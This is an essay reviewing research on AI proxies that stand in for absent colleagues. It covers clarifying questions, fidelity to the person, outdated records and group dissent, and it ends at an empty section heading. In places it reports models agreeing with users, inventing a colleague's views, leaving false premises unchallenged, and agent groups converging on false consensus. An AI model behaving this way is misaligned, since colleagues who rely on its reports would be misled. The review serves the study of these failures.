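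*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analyzed logs of people using chatbots. Users clarified things in 6% of their turns and the chatbots in 2%. In comparison data where a human played the assistant, the human also asked for or offered clarification in only 2% of turns. But users had to correct a misunderstanding in 18% of turns with chatbots, compared with 3% with human assistants. The human assistants seem to have needed fewer questions to avoid misunderstandings, though the two sets of conversations involved different tasks, and easier requests could explain part of the gap.

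Whether a model asks questions when it should is therefore more informative than how often it asks. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues built a test from 1,740 real prompts, only some of which needed a clarifying or follow-up question. Models available in early 2025 asked a question in 2% of the cases that needed one and correctly held back in 96% of the cases that didn't.

Results published in 2026 are more mixed. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, models had to pick out a target from a description and could ask for help. GPT-5-mini asked on 13% of items, and a small Qwen model almost never asked. A large Qwen model asked on 24%, but only 42% of its questions were relevant to the task.

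Su and Cardie (2026) found in *Knowing but Not Showing* that models can recognize a question as ambiguous and still answer it without asking for clarification. They gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the question, the models almost always answered it, and none asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

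Su and Cardie also found that models asked for clarification even less often when relevant Wikipedia passages were added to the prompt. The passages seemed to act as a sign that the question had an answer, whether or not the person's meaning was clear. A proxy works by finding relevant records, so the old message saying that 30 seconds worked fine could have a similar effect. The experiment used trivia questions and models that are now several generations old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so somebody should repeat it with current models and office records.

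The best evidence that models can ask many more questions comes from AI agents at work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. According to the software company Cosmic, the agent asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and people interrupted it in 7.1%. Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features may affect how often it stops. Still, these numbers are strong evidence against the view that language models are inherently unable to ask questions.

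### A missing detail or a mistaken question

A clarifying question can ask for a missing detail ("Which service do you mean?") or raise the possibility that the engineer is asking about the wrong thing ("Why do you want to change the timeout at all?"). A proxy could be excellent at getting details and never question a premise. In the timeout case, such a proxy would have found out exactly which setting the engineer meant and then helped her change it.

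Most of the measurements above concern missing details. Su and Cardie's categories of ambiguity include an unspecified time, place or version, and several people who share a name, but none covers a question that rests on a mistake. Their category of scope is closest to the engineer's problem, since "safe" could mean safe for the payment service or safe for the whole checkout. People often explained ambiguity in terms of scope, while the models strongly underused that category and favoured explanations based on unclear names and versions.

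Anthropic's list of reasons why Claude Code stops is similar. It stops to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%), to obtain missing credentials or access (12%) and to get approval before acting (11%). None of these is a doubt about whether the user should be doing the task. The remaining 8% may include such doubts, and offering a choice between approaches may sometimes imply one. But the most common reason people gave for interrupting Claude Code was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), which suggests it often carried on without a fact it needed.

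Tests of false premises are less encouraging than tests of missing details. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested several widely used models on questions with false assumptions about health, science and general knowledge. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were 2% to 11% more accurate than the others but still left 26% to 42% of the false assumptions unchallenged. The results also depended on how firmly the user stated the assumption. The title of *Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026) describes models' responses to factual errors as ambiguous and ineffective.

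These false assumptions concerned public facts, which a model has a fair chance of getting right. Many premises at work are private, temporary and unwritten. A model that challenged every false claim about health would still have had no grounds to challenge the engineer, because her assumption conflicted only with something the expert had heard over lunch. To catch that kind of mistake, a proxy has to ask for reasons before it has any evidence that something is wrong.

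Models can do this when prompted. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) examined the questions three open models asked when a person's plan and a robot's plan didn't match. Mistral's model averaged six questions, Qwen's four and Gemma's two. Most of the questions were about whether the plan served the person's goal, and fewer than 20% of the Qwen model's questions were purely about what the goal was. These counts don't show whether the questions exposed the mismatch, but "does this plan serve your goal?" is much closer to what the payments expert asked than "which service do you mean?" is.

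### Can a firm just tell the proxy to ask?

Defenders of proxies can fairly say that proxies that ask too few questions are easy to fix. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and researchers continue to publish methods such as *CLAIM* (2026), which uses a model's uncertainty to guide its questions. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues trained a small model to predict from a user's first message whether the conversation would need clarification or a follow-up, and added an instruction to ask only when it predicted that need. With this help, a small Llama model scored 54% on their test, while the larger commercial models scored about 25% without it. A firm could also put its experts' questions into their proxies. A rule such as "before any timeout change, ask what else retries" would have saved the engineer.

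That rule works even if the proxy knows nothing about the checkout page. "Why do you want it?" helped the expert because the engineer's answer reminded him of something. A proxy with no record of the page could get the same answer and have nothing to connect it to. But "What else retries?" prompts the engineer to find out for herself. Questions like this suit a proxy well because they can come from notes on past incidents. They are less likely to catch a new kind of mistake, since somebody has to have thought of the question first.

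A general instruction to ask more questions can also produce them in the wrong places. In 2023 Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 such an instruction in the emotional-support chats. Follow-up questions rose from 11% of messages to 42%, well above the human helpers' 28%, and were somewhat more likely to appear where the helpers had asked them. Clarifying questions rose from none to about 1%, but they matched the places where helpers had asked them no better than chance. The model is old, but a firm could use the method to test proxies. It could take real exchanges in which an expert asked something back, give the expert's proxy the same opening question, and check whether the proxy asks anything that would have brought out the same fact as the expert's question.

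Even good questions may weaken people's checking, because people relax after answering them. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or renting a flat. Each person made three decisions, and in two of them the assistant's answer broke a requirement stated in the task, for example by proposing installation in two weeks when the limit was one. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. The errors appeared equally often in both groups, so the researchers could see how the questions affected people's checking.

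| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, though their general trust in the assistant was no higher. They also accepted 60% of answers unchanged when the error was in a part of the plan the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was in a part the assistant had not asked about. After people told the assistant whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, they apparently felt that installation was settled.

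On these figures, clarifying questions would have to prevent at least a quarter of faulty answers to keep the number people accept from rising. Good questions may well prevent more, since the point of asking is to improve the answer. The experiment could not measure this benefit because the researchers assembled the answers from paragraphs that language models had generated in advance. Its participants were also paid volunteers with little at stake, and an engineer who has dealt with double charges might check more carefully.

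In that experiment, the assistant asked people what they wanted but never asked them to check anything. Zheng and colleagues cite other work in which questions designed to make people reason about an AI's answer helped them recognize flawed claims. A proxy for the payments expert could do this by asking the engineer what else depends on the timeout, and how she knows, before telling her that 30 seconds is fine. It could also ask her to restate the plan and its risks in her own words, as in the last step of I-PASS. If she cannot say what the checkout page does during a slow payment, the proxy can send her to the checkout team.

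## How closely does a proxy match the person it stands for?

The engineer consults the payments expert's proxy because she wants his answer. If any competent answer would do, a general assistant with the same documents might serve her just as well. The proxy's value therefore depends partly on how closely it matches him. Researchers have measured this for AI copies of thousands of people, mostly survey volunteers, who are willing to answer hundreds of questions and answer some of them again weeks later. The results concern opinions and preferences more than technical advice, so they are only an indirect guide to proxies at work.

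### Three measures of fidelity

The simplest measure is agreement. Researchers ask the person and the proxy the same questions and count how often their answers match. For ratings on a scale, they calculate the average gap between the two answers.

However, someone who takes the same survey twice will change some answers for no particular reason, and expecting a proxy to predict those changes would be unfair. Many researchers therefore divide the proxy's accuracy by the person's consistency. If a proxy matches 69% of a person's answers and the person repeats 81% of them two weeks later, the proxy's normalized accuracy is 85%.

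Correlation across individuals measures how well proxies reflect the differences between people. For each question, researchers check whether people who gave higher answers also have proxies that gave higher answers. A correlation of 1 means the proxies' answers rise and fall exactly in step with the people's, and 0 means they don't track the differences between people.

A set of proxies can do well on agreement and badly on correlation. Suppose four colleagues rate how worried they are about a product launch, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely), and a firm tries two sets of proxies:

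| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Omar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's answer | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| First set of proxies | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second set of proxies | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

Both sets are off by one point on average, which counts as 83% accuracy on this scale. The first set also gets the group's average exactly right, but it doesn't show that Omar is more worried than Ana, and a manager who consulted it before the launch would not learn that anyone was alarmed. The second set puts the average too high, but its correlation is a perfect 1.

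### What the tests found

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reported an early large test. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their lives and views. The researchers then gave a language model the full transcript and told it to answer as that person. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, the copies had the 85% normalized accuracy in the example above. Copies given only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 71%, which means much of the score did not depend on the interview.

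A revised version of the study uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives it survey answers as well as the interview. These copies matched people's answers 73% of the time, while the people were about 80% consistent in their own answers. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 59%. But in games where people decided how to divide or invest real money, the copies predicted their choices no better than simply using the average player's choice as the prediction.

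Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built twins of volunteers from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The same people then took part in 19 new studies, and the researchers compared each person with their twin on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular news article. The average correlation across individuals was only 0.20. The twins' accuracy was 74.8%, only slightly above the 73.4% that the same model scored with no information about the person. Random answers scored 62.9%.

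Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins distorted the people they represented:

- Insufficient individuation: the twins' answers varied less than people's did, and were closer to the model's default answers than to the person's.
- Stereotyping: a twin built from all 500 answers resembled one built from demographic facts alone more than it resembled the person.
- Representation bias: twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
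- Ideological bias: twins were more trusting of other people, and more accepting of technology such as hiring algorithms.
- Hyper-rationality: twins knew facts that their people did not, and reasoned more by the book.

Hyper-rationality could help catch mistakes, since a proxy that knows more than the payments expert it stands for may notice something he would miss. Insufficient individuation is more worrying, because a proxy that is too generic may leave out an expert's unusual opinion, which may be the reason for consulting that expert.

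*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains how AI copies can score well on accuracy and poorly on correlation. It compares AI copies in four public datasets with a simple method that predicts everyone will give the average answer to each question. The simple method was more accurate in all four. People's answers to many questions cluster around the average, so a copy that stays close to the average will usually be close to the person too.

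Ahn and colleagues then studied why a person's answers differ from the average. In a dataset where people answered the same questions twice, about 61% of this variation appeared both times. Nearly nine-tenths of that persistent variation was specific to the question, and only a small part came from a general tendency, such as giving high ratings to everything. The AI copies recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. Similarly, knowing that the payments expert is cautious doesn't help much in predicting whether he would object to this particular timeout.

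A proxy built from few records may give the views typical of people like the expert. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), Suchecki and Florès gave two models the survey profiles of 14,000 Europeans and asked for each person's views. The models' answers correlated 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for someone with that profile, but only 0.28 and 0.26 with the person's actual answer. A proxy of a security engineer might similarly give the advice most security engineers would give. That advice could be good, but a colleague would be wrong to report it as that engineer's opinion.

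The strongest result in a professional setting comes from Graham, Harvey and Jha's *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026). They had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officers of named public companies and predict how each would rate their optimism about the American economy from 0 to 100. They compared the predictions with 6,075 real survey responses from 2002 to 2025.

| Earlier answers the model could see | Share of variation in real answers explained |
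|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One to three | 33% |
| More than three | 49% |

The last figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7, far above the 0.20 for the twins in the 19 studies. Some of the variation comes from changes in the economy that affect everyone's answers. But the model's predictions also distinguished between executives within the same quarter and added information beyond each executive's most recent answer. The executives' past answers helped most. In a comparison of prompts, they explained 31% of the variation on their own, while a company profile and web search together explained about 10%.

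These executives were answering the same question every few months. A workplace proxy should likewise match the person most closely when colleagues ask something the person has already answered several times in writing. The person is also least likely to give a surprising answer to those questions.

*Personas Are Not People* (2026) claims more broadly that no simulation built on a fixed persona can reproduce what is specific to a person, however detailed the persona. People belong to several social categories, and the situation determines which one guides their behaviour. An engineer may tell a neighbour that a plan looks fine, then reject it an hour later as the official reviewer. The results for finance chiefs suggest that regularly updated records can still capture a good deal about a person, but a firm should at least tell its proxy which role the person would be playing.

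### The cases in which the person would object

Even a high correlation would not settle whether a proxy can replace a person as a check. Most plans that reach an expert are fine, so the check matters only on the few occasions when the expert would have stopped a bad one. Suppose an expert reviews 100 plans and objects to five, and a firm tries two proxies on the same plans:

| | Same verdict as the expert | Expert's objections the proxy also raises | Objections the expert did not have |
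|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A, which approves everything | 95 of 100 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Proxy B | 90 of 100 | 4 of 5 | 9 |

Proxy A has higher average fidelity but is useless as a check. Proxy B would be far more useful, unless its nine extra objections wasted so much time that people began to ignore it. Some of those objections might even point to mistakes that the expert missed. Overall agreement does not show what share of the person's objections a proxy reproduces or how often it objects when the person did not, so a firm choosing a proxy should ask about both.

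The share of an expert's objections that a proxy reproduces is hard to measure because objections are rare. If a proxy reproduces four out of five, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. To estimate a rate near 80% to within ten percentage points, a firm would need about 60 objections. At five objections per 100 plans, that would require records of about 1,200 reviews. Those records would still omit any doubts the expert never wrote down.

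A firm can avoid some of these problems by creating test cases. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for professional work, recommends testing a proxy on cases kept out of its training material and having the real person decide the same cases from comparable information. The payments expert and his proxy could each review the same 60 plans, half of them with planted faults, which would take the expert a day or two. If he reviewed some of the plans again a month later, the firm would also learn how often he misses a fault he caught the first time, which is the fair standard for his proxy.

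*Work Agents* also distinguishes the quality of a system's work from whose judgment it represents. Quality matters more for catching mistakes, so the test should include a general assistant that has the same documents but isn't told to imitate anyone. If the assistant finds as many faults as the proxy, then using the expert's name gives the check more authority without helping it catch more mistakes.

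### When a colleague doubts the proxy

So far the person judging the proxy has been a researcher who could see the real answers. A colleague who consults it normally sees only the proxy's reply. Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *From Role to Person*, argue that this creates a problem that ordinary AI tools do not have. Suppose the engineer remembers the payments expert as strict about timeouts, so she is surprised when his proxy says that 30 seconds is fine. She has three possible explanations:

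- The proxy's picture of him is incomplete or wrong, perhaps because his files lack something he knows. Andersson and Elmqvist call this a schema gap.
- She is wrong about him, and he really does think 30 is fine. They call this an epistemic gap.
- The language model has failed in some general way, for example by inventing a view or telling her what she wants to hear. They call this a model artifact.

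The reply on her screen looks the same in each case, but depending on which case it is, she might need to correct his file, change her opinion of him or stop trusting the software.

Andersson and Elmqvist arrived at this conceptual argument while designing a simulated workspace with agents that represent real knowledge workers, and they say it is based on design conversations, "not empirical findings". Nobody has yet measured how often colleagues face this confusion or what they do about it.

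All three explanations also concern what the expert thinks, but the engineer mainly needs to know whether 30 seconds is safe. She can sometimes find that out without knowing what he thinks, for example by trying a slow payment on a test system. The confusion matters more when the answer depends on judgment or is hard to test.

### Can people learn where a proxy fails?

People who use an AI tool for long enough often get a sense of when it goes wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes how users learn this over many interactions. They need feedback to do so. Andersson and Elmqvist argue that a proxy's users don't get any, because they have no independent access to the real person's views, and conclude that a proxy's limits are "structurally unlearnable".

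That claim is too strong when the colleague is only busy or on leave. The Axios reporter caught Dara Ladjevardian's clone in a mistake by asking Ladjevardian the same question. The engineer can do the same when the payments expert returns. Each time she checks, she learns something about both the proxy and the expert.

People will mostly check the proxy answers that surprise them. Suppose a proxy gives 200 answers in a year and misrepresents the person in 20 of them. If only five of the 20 sound odd, colleagues may check those five and never discover the other 15. They would learn that odd-sounding answers are unreliable, and might wrongly conclude that the rest are accurate.

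When participants in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) got no feedback, their stated trust in an adviser followed how often the adviser agreed with them, not how accurate the adviser was. In three randomized experiments, reported in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (2021), Lu and Yin also found that agreement affected how much people relied on a model. An engineer who never checks a proxy's answers with the expert it stands for may therefore come to trust the proxy because it tends to approve of her plans.

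Agreement influenced people differently once Lu and Yin told them how well the model performed overall. This suggests that a firm could measure a proxy's limits and tell everyone, so that colleagues don't each have to discover them. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), people read descriptions of how well a model performed on particular kinds of cases. Across studies with 225 participants, these descriptions helped people correct the model's failures and rely on it where it was more accurate. A proxy could carry a similar description, such as "matches him on database settings, but missed half of his objections to payment changes".

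To write such a notice, the firm would have to send the person a random sample of the proxy's answers to check, including ones that nobody doubted. A small sample can be useful, but finding no errors in it proves little. If the payments expert finds nothing wrong with 30 random answers, up to about one in ten of the proxy's answers could still be wrong.

Andersson and Elmqvist's claim is most convincing for someone who has left the firm and can no longer answer questions. Colleagues then have only the results of tests the firm ran beforehand, so a firm that plans to keep a leaver's proxy should test it before their last day. It should also repeat the tests whenever it replaces the language model, because the new model may fail in different places. To retest a leaver's proxy, the firm could reuse the planted faults and the person's recorded verdicts.

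### Sources, labels and a way back to the person

Andersson and Elmqvist propose three remedies. The first is for the proxy to cite the person's own documents. The second is to show whether an answer relays something the person wrote or is the system's inference about what they would think. The third is to give colleagues an easy way to take their doubts to the real person, and a warning when the proxy goes beyond its records.

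In the timeout case, a citation would have shown the engineer that "30 is fine" came from a two-year-old message, and she might then have asked what had changed since. A citation also helps her choose between the three explanations for a surprising answer. If the message exists and says what the proxy claims, the model didn't invent the view, and she knows he held it at least once. Ordinary software can check that a quoted sentence appears in the files, so she doesn't have to trust the language model for that.

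But she cannot tell from a citation what is missing from the records, and a genuine quotation might make her more confident than an unsupported answer would. The proxy could reduce this risk by giving the quotation's date and saying that it found nothing more recent on the subject.

Separating quotation from inference may affect most of what a proxy produces. In their revised study, Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten. The copies had to answer the rest too, because the survey required it. Work records may cover workplace questions better than a life story covers opinion polls. Even so, a proxy needs a third label for answers with no basis in the records, and in those cases it is often best to give no answer in the person's name.

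Of these remedies, only referring the question back to the person can draw on knowledge nobody has written down. If the engineer could forward her question, her reason for asking and the proxy's reply with one click, the expert would have enough context to think of the checkout page. To limit interruptions, the system could require this step only for inferred answers on subjects where mistakes are expensive, such as payments. The change would have to wait until he replied. If he was on leave or had left the firm, the question would have to go to whoever now looks after the payment service.

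Andersson and Elmqvist worry that people will hesitate to doubt a proxy's answer because it can look like doubting the colleague. But a proxy might also make doubt easier to express. An engineer who asks, "Your proxy told me 30 is fine, is that right?" can question the colleague's advice while blaming the software. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the relationship between the two people, and a firm could find out by counting how often people check a proxy's answers with the colleague.

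### When the person has moved on

A proxy that matched the expert perfectly when the firm built it will match him less closely as he learns new things and changes his mind. Regular updates to its files help, though the records often include what happened but not how it changed his views.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can infer that a person's preferences have changed. It used six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users, whose preferences sometimes changed after a life event. In one example, a woman who enjoyed open-ended philosophical discussion became a chief executive and began to want direct advice. She mentioned the new job but not the new preference. The models had to choose the reply that suited her now from five options, one of which suited her old preference.

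All 25 models picked the outdated option more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% of the questions right, though Li and colleagues had kept only questions that models could not answer without the history. Searching the history for relevant passages did not help, but adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 points.

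Memory systems that store facts about a user have a similar weakness. In *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), the best system gave outdated answers to 25.7% of questions about changed preferences, and the worst to 51.4%. A fact that is on topic is easy to retrieve even if it is no longer true. The expert's two-year-old message would come up in any search for "payment timeout", while a note about the checkout page might not contain either word.

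Some things about a person go out of date faster than others. Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people through planned events in their lives and found that only 17.5% of the events caused a large change in several related preferences. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) found that profiles built from one survey still predicted a population's privacy behaviour well four or five years later but noticeably worse after nine, and that attitudes lasted better than behaviour.

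The payments expert's general distrust of automatic retries may likewise outlast his opinion about any particular setting. A firm could therefore keep his general principles in the proxy's file for years, but give each specific recommendation an expiry date, after which the proxy would stop quoting it until he confirmed it. When he changes his mind, he or a colleague should add a sentence recording the change, since the models in *HorizonBench* did much better when given such a sentence. After he leaves, the new owner of the payment service would have to confirm the recommendations, and should delete any they would not make themselves.

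## Can a proxy dissent as the person would?

A proxy with up-to-date records can still fail as a check if it goes along with a bad plan that the person would have opposed. Dissent can bring out facts that others in a group don't have and make them think harder about facts they already know. A proxy can supply a missing fact if someone wrote it down. It is less certain that a proxy can make people think harder, because that may depend on their believing that somebody really disagrees with them.

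### Facts that only one person knows

Psychologists study how groups share facts with a task called a hidden profile, in which members can find the right answer only by pooling facts that each holds alone. In an example adapted from *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), Maya, Tom and Lena have to choose between two suppliers. Seven facts favour supplier A and four favour supplier B. All eleven are equally important, but nobody knows them all.

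| | Facts for A | Facts for B | First preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 1 that everyone knows, 2 that only she knows | 4 that everyone knows | B |
| Tom | 1 that everyone knows, 2 that only he knows | 4 that everyone knows | B |
| Lena | 1 that everyone knows, 2 that only she knows | 4 that everyone knows | B |
| All three together | 7 | 4 | A |

If Maya mentions the two facts only she knows, Tom and Lena will each have five facts for A and four for B, so both should switch to A.

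Now suppose Maya is away and her proxy takes part instead. If she learned her two facts on the phone and never wrote them down, the proxy has one fact for A and four for B. It recommends B, and Tom and Lena have no reason to change their minds. If the facts are in her emails, the proxy can supply them as well as she could.

The proxy might even do better than the person, because people often fail to mention what only they know. Stasser and Titus give two reasons. First, a fact that only one person knows has fewer chances to come up. If each person has a 40% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact known to three people has a 78% chance of reaching the discussion, compared with 40% for one that only Maya knows. Second, people tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer. Maya starts out preferring B, so she is less likely to bring up her two facts for A.

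Stasser and Titus tested this with groups of four students who chose among three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information about the candidates, 83% of groups chose the best one. This fell to 18% when the researchers divided the information so that each member saw only two of that candidate's eight strengths, although the group together still had all of it. The researchers had warned everyone that the others might know things they did not. Discussion mostly strengthened the preferences people brought with them.

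Many later experiments have found the same thing. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups in which every member had all the facts. Groups mentioned more of the information everyone had than of the information only one person had, by about two standard deviations. Groups that talked through a computer did no worse than groups that met in person, so a proxy need not be at a disadvantage just because it communicates by text.

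### Why a mistaken objection can still help

Stasser and Titus also expected groups to share more information if their members disagreed at the start, but their experiment did not support this. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested the idea again in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, with 135 groups of three. The researchers formed the groups according to which of four job candidates each member already preferred, and each group then chose one candidate.

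| Members' views before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 7% |
| They disagreed, and nobody favoured the best candidate | 26% |
| They disagreed, and at least one favoured the best candidate | 62% |
| Everyone had all the information | 100% |

The groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for those that agreed, and brought up 71% of the available information rather than 54%. It made little difference whether one person disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with one another.

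The second row of the table supports the case for proxies. Groups did better when someone objected to the favourite, even if that person preferred another wrong candidate. A proxy's objection may therefore be useful even when the person it represents would not have objected, because it gives the group a reason to keep talking. But the dissenters in this experiment were people who believed what they argued and could defend it for half an hour.

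### When models talk to one another

Some firms may end up with several proxies in the same discussion. Zoom and Otter.ai have already piloted digital stand-ins for meetings (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026, *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*). In the supplier example, three proxies could exchange facts in seconds if each one raised the facts only it had.

Language models have often failed to do this. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested 15 models on 65 hidden-profile tasks. A single model that had all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. When the researchers divided the facts among several copies of a model and had them discuss the problem, accuracy was 30.1%. The researchers also tested people on three of the tasks. After discussion, people were right 38.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 was right 23.3%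 of the time.

The models could use the missing facts once they had them. On 18 of the tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents averaged 3.7% accuracy, but this rose to 92.6% when the software made every agent disclose all its information in its first message. Accuracy also rose, to 80%, with a simple procedure. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the current favourite might be wrong. Each then summarized the best evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. A firm could impose such a procedure on proxies more easily than on human colleagues, although disclosing everything in a person's records would raise confidentiality problems.

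Telling some agents to be contrary had less predictable results. One dissenter among four GPT-4.1 agents raised accuracy from 23% to 49%. The same change cut the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 89% to 31%, because its agents had already been sharing information well. A firm therefore cannot assume that telling proxies to disagree will improve their discussion. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may need less help.

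Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, comes closer to testing proxies, since each AI agent started with one real person's answer to a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. The people had given these answers before discussing the puzzle in small groups, and Shao had the agents discuss it in the same groups. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, the people ended in full agreement 51% of the time, compared with 85% for the agents in the model's ordinary chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode.

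The agents also usually gave up the views they represented. At the end, 35% of answers in chat mode and 17% in reasoning mode still matched the agent's initial belief. In a version of the puzzle that replaced the familiar letters and numbers with words, 74% of the reasoning-mode groups agreed unanimously on a wrong answer. In chat mode, groups reached agreement 31% of the time when agents could not see one another's messages and 87% of the time when they could.

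Shao's agents were given only one answer from each person. A proxy with years of someone's emails has more information to keep it close to that person's view, and extra instructions to stay in role reduced agreement somewhat. Still, a manager who reads that five colleagues' proxies all support a plan should not conclude that the five colleagues would. It would be safer to collect each proxy's view before it sees the others' and show the manager those first answers.

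### Real dissent and assigned dissent

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the favoured plan, whatever they personally think. Organizations use the role to get the benefits of dissent without waiting for a dissenter. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared a person who really disagreed with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the position they argued, one known to disagree with it, and one whose own view nobody knew. Groups produced more and better solutions with the real dissenter than with any of the three. One reason may be that, in an earlier study, a devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think up more support for their original view.

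In an interview, Schlitz's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Charlan Nemeth argues that people reconsider when they discover that someone else believes something very different. A colleague playing a role may make the same arguments, but Nemeth says "you can't argue with the person who's pretending".

A proxy resembles both a sincere dissenter and an assigned devil's advocate. If a payments expert once wrote that he opposed long timeouts, and his proxy quotes him, a real person holds the view. If the proxy only infers that he would object, there may be nobody who holds it. In either case, the objection comes from a system that the firm has assigned to speak for him. The closest match in Nemeth and colleagues' experiment is the devil's advocate who was known to agree with the assigned position. That person was sincere but still had less effect than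 an ordinary dissenter, which suggests that assigning the role is part of what makes the dissent less effective.

But the proxy may not need to be in the room to have an effect. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues mention experiments in which people encountered a dissenting opinion only on paper or through the experimenter, and it still improved their solutions. A quotation from a respected colleague, with its date, might work similarly. An objection that the software inferred and attributed to the colleague would be more like role-play, and once people learned that the software sometimes made such objections up, they could easily start to dismiss the genuine ones.

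The evidence for assigned dissent is also stronger than Nemeth's criticism might suggest. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed the problem freely, but had more personal conflict. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups whose members already disagreed were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing course of action if they had a devil's advocate. A proxy may therefore be better than no dissenter, even if it is less effective than a real one.

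Nemeth herself accepts one substitute. After the investment firm Finchwood Capital decides to buy a stock, it requires someone to spend several days writing a memo arguing that the decision is wrong, and then to answer questions about it. She calls this "a clone of authentic dissent". A proxy could draft such a memo in a minute, but that would defeat much of the purpose, because the effort of writing it makes the author think. The proxy would be more useful for questioning the author afterwards.

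Researchers could settle much of this by showing groups the same objection to the same plan with different labels. Some groups would be told that a colleague wrote it last week, some that the colleague's proxy inferred it, and some that a general assistant was instructed to write it. If groups that thought it came from the proxy raised as many new facts as groups that thought it came from the colleague, the worry about authenticity would be much weaker.

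### AI devil's advocates in human groups

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that represents nobody. In the study, 138 groups of three strangers did a hidden-profile task about hiring a professor. In two-thirds of the groups, a language model followed the text chat and stepped in when it judged this would help. It summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members to contribute, or argued for another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It could not see the candidates' ratings and did not know the right answer.

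Without the model, 15 of 46 groups (33%) agreed unanimously on the best candidate. That rose to 26 of 46 (57%) when the model wrote to each member privately, and was the same when it wrote to the whole group. Groups whose members all saw the model's messages also shared more of the facts about the best candidate that only one person held, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7.

The experiment can't show how much the devil's advocate contributed, because the model also wrote summaries and encouraged people to speak. Members of groups with a model sent about 60% more messages agreeing on a choice, so reaching a decision may have helped as much as questioning one. The task was also easier than many hidden profiles, since members started with different favourites. In an earlier large experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), a model also facilitated a hidden-profile task. According to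 Córdova and colleagues, this increased information sharing but did not reliably improve decisions.

AI dissent may also support a person who already disagrees. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) added an AI devil's advocate to groups with a junior member. One junior member felt less isolated because "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion". The effect on decisions was subtle, and another junior member questioned whether it justified the extra mental effort.

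These assistants did not need anyone's emails and could raise an objection without attributing it to a colleague. A firm that wants ideas challenged more in meetings should probably try one before it builds proxies. A proxy adds something when its records contain a fact or a past objection that the people in the meeting don't know about.

### Rodney Rocha's unsent email

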